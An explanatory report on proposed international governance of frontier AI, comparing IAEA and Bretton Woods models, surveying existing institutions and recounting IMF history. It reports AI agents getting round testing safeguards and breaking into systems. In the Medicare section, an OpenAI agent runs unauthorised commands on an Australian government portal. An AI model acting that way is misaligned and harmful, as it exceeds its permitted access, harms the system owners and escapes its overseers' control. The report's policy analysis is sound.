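# An international regime for frontier AI modelled on Bretton Woods and the IAEA

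## What is being proposed, and why these two models?

An international regime for frontier AI would be the rules, institutions and procedures by which states jointly govern the most capable general-purpose AI models. Company heads, scholars and governments have proposed such regimes since 2023, and many of the proposals draw on postwar models. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The other is the group of economic institutions that grew out of a 1944 conference of 44 governments at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire.

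### The September 2026 Call

On 21 September 2026 Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on the margins of the UN General Assembly. The signatories call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, test every model before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they can trust. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. This institution would set standards, enable verification (checking,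 by inspection or technical means, whether a party keeps its commitments) and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

The Call is cautiously worded. States would "explore" an institution that would "enable" verification, which leaves open whether the institution's own staff would inspect anything. Some press accounts made the plan sound firmer than it is. For example, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, on cash.ch, described a body that sets binding standards and carries out checks, but the signatories promised neither. The Call is not binding, as the Hindustan Times pointed out, and it does not found an agency or specify the thresholds. The signatories also did not ask anyone to slow or pause development, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which cited an interview Stubb and Støre gave to Politico.

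They said they were acting because of a series of recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. Enikos linked this statement to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The coalition formed quickly. Støre recalled that Canadian prime minister Mark Carney replied to his message within ten minutes to say that Canada was in, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*.

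On the evening of the launch, Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, answered the question of what an appeal changes by saying that governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic means they have, because a few companies in a few countries lead the research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, was unconvinced. He told reporters that a world agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on, and that the European Union and the United States could already enforce existing laws against them (cash.ch). His point about timing is strong, but governments could negotiate an agreement and act at home at the same time. A national legislature can require testing before release, as the Call requests, without waiting for a treaty.

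The number of signatories depends on the date and on whether one counts leaders or countries. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so reports of "22 countries" confuse leaders with states. The list included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By 30 October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr.

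The United States and China, home to the leading developers, did not sign at the launch, nor did Britain, France, Italy, Poland or India. Not all of them were opposed. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that the British prime minister preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. France convened a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the launch and hosted its own gathering in Paris on 9 November.

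The Paris gathering produced a second text, which names the Call among the efforts it builds on. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Google, Meta and xAI are not on that list. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which lists the US treasury secretary among the participants. Paris therefore brought developers into the effort, but it went little further than the Call had towards creating an institution.

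The two initiators have been more specific about the form of that institution in interviews than in their text. Støre compared it to the IAEA in an interview with the Norwegian newspaper VG, A News reported. Stubb told Politico that he and Støre would prefer a new body resembling the IAEA within the UN system. He added that the choice should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of the UN label. Enikos took this as a reference to President Trump's scepticism about the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20 would take up the work, since both are more focused than the UN.

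### The technical terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. Each model is a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. To train it, the developer runs huge amounts of text, code and other data through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times.

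Compute is the processing power that training and running a model require, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers count the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them one arithmetic operation by a computer. For language models a common rule of thumb puts the total for a training run at

FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens in the training data),

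where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data thus needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish the job in a little over 17 days.

Regulators like to use training compute as a measure because they can estimate it before training begins, and because they can count chips and data centres. EU lawmakers, for instance, presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But compute is only loosely related to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount.

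A capability threshold instead triggers extra duties when a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, or to break into well-defended networks without human guidance. This is closer to what governments worry about, but it is harder to apply, because testers have to discover the ability by experiment, usually after the developer has spent most of the money, and they can miss it. The signatories of the Call chose capability thresholds and left later negotiators to define them.

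Open-weight models complicate both approaches. Their developers publish the trained weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. A rule requiring testing before release can still cover such a model, but an order to withdraw it would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### Where the IAEA comparison comes from

OpenAI did much to popularise the comparison. In May 2023 three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short statement about future systems that would surpass human experts in most fields. They wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA to oversee efforts to build such systems. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require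 audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a model is deployed, and set security requirements. They suggested tracking compute and energy use as a practical starting point. They wanted the agency to concentrate on risks to human survival and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. Models below the threshold would be exempt from these requirements.

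António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, took up the idea within weeks. In June 2023 he told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, and noted that only member states could create one. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI that July, he welcomed calls for a new UN body and named the IAEA, the UN's civil aviation agency and its climate science panel as possible models. He also welcomed the Call in September 2026.

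The Call is milder than the OpenAI statement. OpenAI's founders described an authority with power over individual projects, including the power to limit deployment. The leaders who signed the Call in 2026 described an institution that would convene governments once a model had crossed a threshold, with no stated power over the developer. A company risks little by asking for a strong regulator when none is in prospect, and some observers doubt the industry's good faith. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former chief of staff at the OECD, says that the executives now calling for a pause are also rushing to build more powerful systems.

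In these arguments, the IAEA mainly represents outside inspection of a technology that has great civilian uses but could also kill very large numbers of people. The agency also helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, though this role tends to be neglected in the comparison. For a country without frontier AI developers, this kind of help may matter more than inspections.

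### Where the Bretton Woods comparison comes from

People have used the Bretton Woods comparison more loosely, to mean different things. In 2020, Rohinton Medhora and Taylor Owen called for a "digital Bretton Woods", a founding effort like that of 1944 in which governments would work out common rules for data and digital platforms. They were not yet writing about frontier AI as people now understand it.

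Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, came closer in their 2023 essay *The AI Power Paradox*. They modelled what they called technoprudential oversight on the Bank for International Settlements, the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), one of the two institutions that the 1944 conference created. Financial authorities watch for dangers to the whole system as well as to individual banks, and Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a Geotechnology Stability Board to do the same for AI. They were interested in monitoring risk and containing crises, and the lending that made the IMF powerful plays little part in their argument.

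Carney has proposed something similar, a global body for "technology stability" that would help set rules and limits, according to an account relayed by Reporter.gr. He chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018, and his wording suggests he may be thinking more of the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis than of the 1944 Bretton Woods agreements. The Call does not mention Bretton Woods, and the Journal's reporters compared the leaders' effort to the early nuclear treaties.

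Bretton Woods can add the idea of several linked institutions to the IAEA model. The IMF combined exchange-rate rules with emergency loans for members in difficulty, the World Bank lent for reconstruction and development, and separate talks led to a trade agreement in 1947. States accepted common rules in return for access to finance and markets, an exchange that an inspectorate alone does not offer.

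### What a combined regime would cover

A regime that drew on both models would have to deal with at least five matters.

- Safety standards: which tests a developer must run, who checks the results, and what happens when a model fails. The Call and the Paris declaration concentrate on this.
- Security, meaning protection against theft of a model and against its use for attacks. Stubb named AI-made biological weapons, cyberattacks by autonomous agents and "killer robots" as his main fears. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, advised the Security Council to begin with narrow agreements that every member can support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons.
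- Access and benefits. The signatories of the Call want to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries, but the only goods they offer to share are scientific capacity, expertise and evaluation. They do not mention compute, money or the models themselves.
- Economic shocks, such as a sudden loss of jobs or of tax revenue. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, discusses a statement of July 2026 in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 Nobel laureates among them, warned of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. The warning shows how seriously economists take the possibility, but its four sentences leave no room for the design of an institution. The IPS Journal author complained that the Security Council's briefing in September left out economic and labour effects altogether.
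- Emergencies, in which a model crosses a threshold or escapes control and governments need to talk within hours. The Call provides for shared incident reports and for convening states. In Paris, ABC Color reported, the signatories undertook to strengthen early warning.

None of the proposals described here covers all five, and none combines the two models in full. OpenAI's statement and the Call both propose an inspectorate, one with strong powers and the other with weak ones. Bremmer, Suleyman and Carney propose monitoring systemic risk. LaForge and Orr come closest to the exchange at the heart of Bretton Woods. They suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU should open their combined markets only to companies that meet agreed safety requirements, and should pool money for research and testing facilities. Even their proposal, as PYMNTS summarises it,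 includes no fund for countries that AI harms economically. The combined regime therefore takes parts from several authors, who did not design them to fit together.

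## What does existing international AI governance leave undone?

Institutions already work on almost every part of that agenda. But those with worldwide membership can mostly only advise, and the European Commission, which has the strongest powers over developers, uses them for the EU market. At the end of 2026, the work is divided roughly as follows.

| Function | Who does it now | With what powers | What is missing |
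|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Summarises published research; may not prescribe policy | Access to unreleased models and company records |
| Standards | The OECD, the G7 and technical standards bodies | Voluntary principles and codes | A common pass mark that developers must meet |
| Testing | National AI safety institutes, linked in a network | Mostly test what companies agree to hand over | A right to test |
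| Incident reporting | The EU's AI Office; the OECD, from news reports | A legal duty on developers, inside the EU only | A duty to warn the country affected |
| Verification | No international body; the Commission for the EU market | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Inspectors with a right of entry across borders |
| Emergency convening | The UN Security Council | Can meet at once and bind all states, unless a permanent member vetoes | An agreed trigger and technical staff |
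| Access | Developers and their home governments; UN training schemes; China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization | None over developers | Any assurance that access will continue |
| Enforcement | The European Commission; national regulators and courts | Fines and orders within their own territory | Penalties or remedies for harm elsewhere |

### What the United Nations has set up

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group Guterres appointed in 2023, made seven recommendations in its September 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. UN members adopted two and took up the others only in part.

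- A scientific panel: adopted. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.
- A policy dialogue: adopted, though the Advisory Body wanted two meetings a year and the Assembly chose one. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance began in Geneva in July 2026 and moves to New York in 2027.
- An exchange for technical standards: partly. The main international standards organisations now share a database.
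- A network for training and capacity building: encouraged, without a central institution to run it.
- A global fund for AI: not adopted in 2024. Members asked Guterres for options for voluntary financing instead.
- A framework for data: reduced to a working group on data governance under an existing UN commission.
- An AI office in the UN secretariat: partly. Guterres turned his technology envoy's office into an office for all digital and emerging technologies.

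Neither of the two new bodies, the Panel and the Dialogue, can require anything of a state or a company. The Panel covers only civilian AI, and the Dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs. The Panel called for stronger protections after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026), but its members can only assess what companies publish or choose to tell them.

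The Advisory Body also considered an international AI agency but decided not to propose one yet. It added that states might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The break-ins of 2026 might be evidence that the risks have reached that point, although the Advisory Body did not say how to judge this.

### Tests, codes and treaties

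Most of the practical cooperation on testing came out of the AI summits. At Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, large companies agreed to let newly founded state institutes test their models. A column in the Deccan Herald contrasted those specific commitments with the "hazy goals" of the Paris summit in February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that 61 countries and regional blocs signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain declined. India hosted the next summit in February 2026.

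The institutes now compare methods and run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but no treaty underpins this work. Britain's institute relies on developers' consent to examine models before release, and in most countries a developer that refused would break a promise but not a law. In Seoul, 16 companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks and to share more sensitive details with trusted parties such as their home governments. OpenAI's home government is the United States, even when its models affect other countries.

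The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for AI in 2019. The G7 added a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima process, and the OECD publishes companies' own reports on how they follow it. The OECD also tracks AI incidents, but it draws on news stories, so it cannot warn a government of a breach before journalists report it.

The only binding treaty specifically on AI was opened for signature in September 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe may join. The United States, Canada and Japan have signed, but the treaty binds only states that ratify it. Parties must assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they have considerable freedom in how they apply this to private companies. They may exempt national security, and the treaty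 does not cover research on unreleased systems unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The EU AI Act goes further. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for these reports, for example five days after a company learns of a serious cybersecurity breach. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

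Some of the EU's rules also help people outside Europe, because a developer that tests a model to comply with them will usually sell the same model in Brazil or Australia. But the developer must send its reports to European authorities, and governments elsewhere have no right to receive them.

### The Security Council briefing and the Paris commitments

On paper, the UN Security Council is more powerful than any of these bodies because it can order every UN member to act. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Altman, Amodei, Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel. Bengio told the council that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security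 Council of security risks*.

The speakers' requests closely match the empty cells in the table. Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, as *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports. Amodei asked for better verification and for international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and urged governments to develop their own expertise and share best practices. The United States and China can each veto a resolution. At the time, they were also discussing their own notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

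The Paris declaration of 9 November is the newest part of international AI governance. The French presidency posted the text that evening as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). By the next day, the original six governments had been joined by Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, which had stayed off the September Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists all nine governments and nine companies. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the first list, has dropped off without explanation. The French and Dutch copies include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada does not, so it was probably added late.

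In the declaration, developers "commit" to disclose what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they pose, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. That is a real step after a summer in which agents escaped from companies' own tests. But developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and consistent with existing arrangements, which allows a company to carry on much as before. All signatories agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format as part of the common evaluation framework. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

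The wording is weaker on incidents. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they set no deadline for reporting an incident and named no office to receive the report. Governments also recognise a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for damage that crosses borders. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* likewise found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

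### An AI agent in an Australian government portal

A case from June 2026 illustrates the practical effect of these arrangements. OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending in Australia. According to documents later tabled in the Australian parliament and set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found that it could run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

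An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in California. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also ask why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). No treaty obliged OpenAI to watch its agents closely enough to catch it. The voluntary codes ask developers to manage risks, and EU law requires this for models on the EU market, though it is uncertain how far that requirement covers internal experiments.

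OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing past runs. No international rule required anyone to warn Canberra. The Hiroshima code only encourages developers to share information about incidents. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, and an agent reading files in a statistics portal probably doesn't meet that definition. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to tell Brussels, not Canberra. OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches was at their own discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*. For nuclear accidents, states agreed a convention within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 that obliges them to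 notify countries at risk.

The US government had no clear duty either. States generally accept that they should not knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state, but they disagree about how far this binds them in cyberspace. Any such duty would also depend on whether Washington knew of the intrusion, and OpenAI had no international obligation to report it to the government.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, about a security vulnerability. It used an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute were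 not told until nine days after the email. The institute belongs to the international testing network, but the network has no alert system that would have reached it sooner. The defence minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the company notified the government. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, says that Marles did not know what Altman knew at the time.

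Australia could investigate its own server, but OpenAI held the record of what the agent had done. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence. If it had refused, Australia could have sought help from the United States under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which commits its parties, including both countries, to help one another collect electronic evidence. That help depends on a criminal investigation. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian police had not opened one because nobody had formally reported a crime.

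Sources also disagree on whether there was a crime to report. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), drawing on the Associated Press, says this is unclear. The experts in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) wanted a prosecution. Offences of illegal access usually require intent, and OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend.

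OpenAI apologised, but no international rule gave Australia a remedy. A state is normally responsible for a private company's conduct only if it directs or controls that conduct, so Australia had no obvious claim against the United States. It could have sued OpenAI in an ordinary court, but it would have had to prove a loss. Stone asked officials how much staff time and outside help the response had required, and they could not tell him.

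On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. He plans independent evaluation of advanced models, prompt reporting of incidents and a regulator that can impose fines, and the government intends to introduce a bill in 2027. The duty to report is still only a plan. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review as recommending that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no start date.

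### More money, or new powers?

The Australian case gives some support to Kratsios's position that countries should build their own expertise and share what works. About 93 days passed between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to send its email, and the Australian government took the last nine to pass the news to the prime minister's office. An international duty to notify would have shortened only the 30-day delay. Under a five-day deadline like the one in the EU's code, Canberra would have been notified by 16 August, 25 days sooner than it was. Better monitoring at OpenAI and a better-run inbox at Services Australia would have dealt with the other two delays, and a national law can require better monitoring without any new agency.

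Australia could also enforce such a law. Stone cites a commercial directory that puts OpenAI's staff there at roughly 75, and a company with offices and customers in a country risks losing business if it doesn't comply. If enough large markets adopted similar rules, developers would probably follow them everywhere, and a network of national regulators might achieve this sooner than a new agency. Funding would also help the many countries that have no institute able to test a frontier model, since it could pay for an existing institute elsewhere to train their staff or publish its results in a form they can use.

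Money helps much less when a country has little leverage. If the agent had entered a ministry in Sierra Leone, its government could have passed the same law as Australia, but threatening to fine OpenAI or shut it out of a small market would put little pressure on the company. Access to models raises a similar problem. In June 2026, the week before G7 leaders discussed AI at Evian, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. Newsday reported that President Macron called this a "strictly nationalist" reaction. Other governments could complain, but no international body, whatever its budget, had the authority to review the decision.

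Verification has the same problem. Stone points out that AI companies hold almost all the evidence an affected organisation needs, and no existing international body can demand logs from a developer in another country or send inspectors to its data centres. The safety institutes may well be the right bodies to do this, since they already have the technical staff. But governments, including the developer's home government, would have to agree to give them a right of entry. Founding a new agency would require much the same consent. People who say that existing bodies need only more authority therefore accept that a power is missing, and disagree with the agency's supporters mainly about who should hold it.

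## How did Bretton Woods work, and why did states accept it?

Governments seldom let outsiders supervise what they consider their own business. At Bretton Woods, they accepted common rules and outside supervision of the value of their currencies in return for finance. What each side gave up in 1944, and how long it kept its word, helps show whether states could make a similar exchange over AI.

### The problem of the 1930s

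During the Great Depression, many governments tried to save jobs by devaluing their currencies. Suppose a British machine costs £100 and a pound buys $5, so an American pays $500. If Britain lets the pound fall to $4, the price drops to $400 and British factories win orders that would have gone to American ones. The United States can then devalue the dollar, which cancels Britain's gain and leaves traders in both countries unsure of next month's prices. Governments also put up trade barriers, and Ghizoni writes in *Creation of the Bretton Woods System* that these policies together made the Depression worse.

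A country that gave up devaluation on its own would have lost orders to countries that still devalued. It also needed another way to cope with a payments deficit, in which a country spends more abroad than it earns there and uses up its gold and foreign currency. The planners in London and Washington therefore combined a common exchange-rate rule with a fund that countries could borrow from.

American officials also wanted to prevent another war. In *The Bretton Woods Debates*, Raymond Mikesell (1994), who worked on the plans as a young economist at the US Treasury, recalls that officials partly blamed German and Japanese aggression on the Depression, trade discrimination and unpaid debts from the First World War. He admits that the causal link was unclear, but the argument later helped to sell the agreement to the American public.

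### Keynes's plan and White's plan

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who advised the British Treasury, and Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury's chief international economist, wrote the main drafts, at first without seeing each other's work.

Keynes's *Proposals for an International Clearing Union* recommended a bank for central banks, with its own currency, the bancor. If Britain bought more abroad than it sold, the Union would debit Britain's account and credit the accounts of the countries it owed. Members could move bancor only to one another's accounts, so the Union could never run out of it. Each country's overdraft limit, called its quota, would be based on its trade before the war.

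Keynes also wanted countries with surpluses to share the work of restoring balance. A member would pay 1 percent a year on the part of its average balance above a quarter of its quota, and another 1 percent on the part above half, whether it owed the money or was owed it. With a quota of 1,000 million bancor and an average balance of 600 million, the yearly charge would be

0.01 × (600 − 250) + 0.01 × (600 − 500) = 4.5 million bancor.

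The Union could require a heavily indebted member to devalue its currency before borrowing more. A member with a large surplus had to discuss remedies, such as lower tariffs, but made the final decision itself.

White proposed a fixed pool instead. Members would pay in gold and their own currencies, and a country in deficit would buy the foreign currency it needed from the pool. The United States could then lose no more than it had contributed, and its quota in the eventual International Monetary Fund (IMF) was $2.75 billion. Its exposure under Keynes's plan was far larger. American critics calculated that quotas might total $38 billion, including $8 billion for the United States. If every other country used its whole overdraft to buy American goods, the United States would end up holding $30 billion in bancor.

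The British replied, reasonably, that other countries would run surpluses too and that the Union could restrain heavy borrowers. But the Americans would supply most of the credit, and they thought Congress would reject an overdraft scheme. *Why White, Not Keynes?* (Boughton, 2002) attributes White's success to American economic strength and to White's views, which were more multilateral than Keynes's and put more weight on monetary discipline. American economic strength probably mattered more, since Mikesell says that Washington rejected automatic credit from the beginning, and he thought Keynes's plan was technically better in several respects.

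Keynes won some changes to White's plan. The pool grew from $5 billion to $8.8 billion, and a new clause let members restrict purchases from a country whose currency had become scarce in the Fund. Still, *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (Boughton, 2024) describes what the conference adopted as essentially White's plan.

By the time 730 delegates met in July 1944, the United States and Britain had agreed on most of the terms, with Canadian support. Mikesell, who served on the conference's technical secretariat, calls its democratic procedure a facade. The World Bank's history gives more credit to other countries, which attended the earlier consultations and brought proposals for the Bank. These countries could influence details, especially their own contributions, but had little chance of reopening the main agreement.

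### Pegs, quotas and loans

Each member declared a value for its currency in gold or dollars and agreed to keep the market rate within 1 percent of it. The United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. When traders sold francs, for example, the French central bank had to buy francs with its dollars to hold up the price. If its dollars ran low, France could reduce spending at home, borrow from the IMF or lower the franc's declared value.

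A member could change its peg only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term that the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, did not define. It needed the IMF's consent once the total change exceeded 10 percent. In practice, a government presented its case to the other members, who judged it. The IMF could refuse a devaluation but could not order one. Mikesell thinks the procedure probably made governments put off necessary devaluations, because news of a request might leak and set off a rush to sell the currency.

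In the IMF a quota is a member's financial share. It determines how much the member pays in, largely determines its votes, and governs how much it can borrow. Mikesell wrote the first formula in April 1943:

Quota = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y),

where Y is national income, R is holdings of gold and dollars, M is average imports, V is the largest variation in exports and X is average exports. White had told him what the answer should be. The United States was to get about $2.9 billion, Britain about half of that, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again, since President Roosevelt had chosen these four as the leading powers. Mikesell spent four days trying out weights and estimating national incomes until the results came close.

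At the conference, Mikesell gave delegates a 20-minute talk on how the quotas were calculated without revealing the formula. Pierre Mendès-France, who led the French delegation, was furious that France's quota was smaller than China's. Mikesell thought the French quota was too low, and he concluded that the secrecy had caused needless mistrust. He also thought it illogical to use one number for contributions, borrowing and votes, since a poor country may need large loans but be unable to contribute much.

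The IMF now publishes its formula, which weights the size of the economy at 50 percent, openness at 30, economic variability at 15 and reserves at 5. But members still negotiate over the results.

A country borrowed from the IMF by buying dollars with its own currency, and repaid the loan by buying that currency back. A country with a quota of $100 million typically paid in $25 million in gold and $75 million in its own currency. It could then normally buy up to $25 million a year until the IMF held $200 million worth of its currency, so it could draw $125 million over five years.

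Keynes wanted members to have an automatic right to these sums, so that they could plan ahead. White insisted that the IMF be able to refuse a country whose policies were making its deficit worse. The Articles were ambiguous, but White's view prevailed in practice. For loans above a first slice, the IMF came to require that a government agree to measures such as a smaller budget deficit, and it pays out the money in instalments as the government carries out those measures. The IMF has applied these conditions unevenly. Mikesell points to the large credits it gave Russia in the 1990s despite inflation of 30 percent a month, and suspects the larger members had political reasons.

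The World Bank, by contrast, was to make or guarantee long-term loans, mostly for specific projects. Members paid in only a fifth of its capital and pledged the rest to back its debts, so the Bank could borrow from private investors and lend the money on. Only members of the IMF could join the Bank, and Mikesell often had the impression that White saw the Bank mainly as "the bait" for accepting the IMF's rules.

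### Votes and the American veto

Each member has a small number of basic votes, the same for all, and further votes in proportion to its quota. The United States had 16.52 percent of the total according to *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019). Most decisions need only a simple majority, so other members can outvote it on a loan. But some need 85 percent, and if every other member votes in favour, the result is

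100 − 16.52 = 83.48 percent,

which is not enough. Any group of members with more than 15 percent can block such a decision in the same way, but only the United States can do it alone.

Decisions that require 85 percent of the IMF's votes include amending the Articles and expelling a member. The United States can therefore prevent its own expulsion. It can also block changes to the distribution of votes, which has made the system slow to adapt. In 2010 members agreed to reforms that would give more weight to emerging economies. The governance changes needed approval from three-fifths of the 188 members, holding 85 percent of the votes (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Congress withheld American consent until December 2015.

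The high threshold that gives the United States a veto in the IMF also makes it harder for the country to pass its own proposals, because at 85 percent many other combinations of countries can block a decision too. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites Dennis Leech's finding that American power in the IMF, measured by how often the country's votes change the result, is much greater than its share of votes but declines steeply as the required majority rises.

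### Why states joined

At the end of the war the United States held more than half of the world's monetary gold, and its factories were intact. Other countries needed dollars to buy American food, fuel and machinery. The IMF and the Bank promised some of those dollars, though many officials already knew the sums were too small to cover the immediate shortage.

Britain's acceptance depended heavily on money from outside the two institutions. Britain had promised to end trade discrimination in return for wartime supplies under the American lend-lease programme, but Parliament was unlikely to ratify Bretton Woods without a further loan. In December 1945 the United States agreed to lend Britain $3.75 billion at 2 percent interest, to be repaid over 50 years, and the two governments wrote off more than $20 billion of wartime aid. Keynes told the House of Lords that the Americans had driven a hard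 bargain, and advised it to accept.

The wartime alliance also helped, because governments were used to working with Washington and wanted to continue. Forty-four countries took part, but the consent behind the agreement was much narrower, because many European delegations represented governments in exile with little influence, and most of Asia and Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote of its own.

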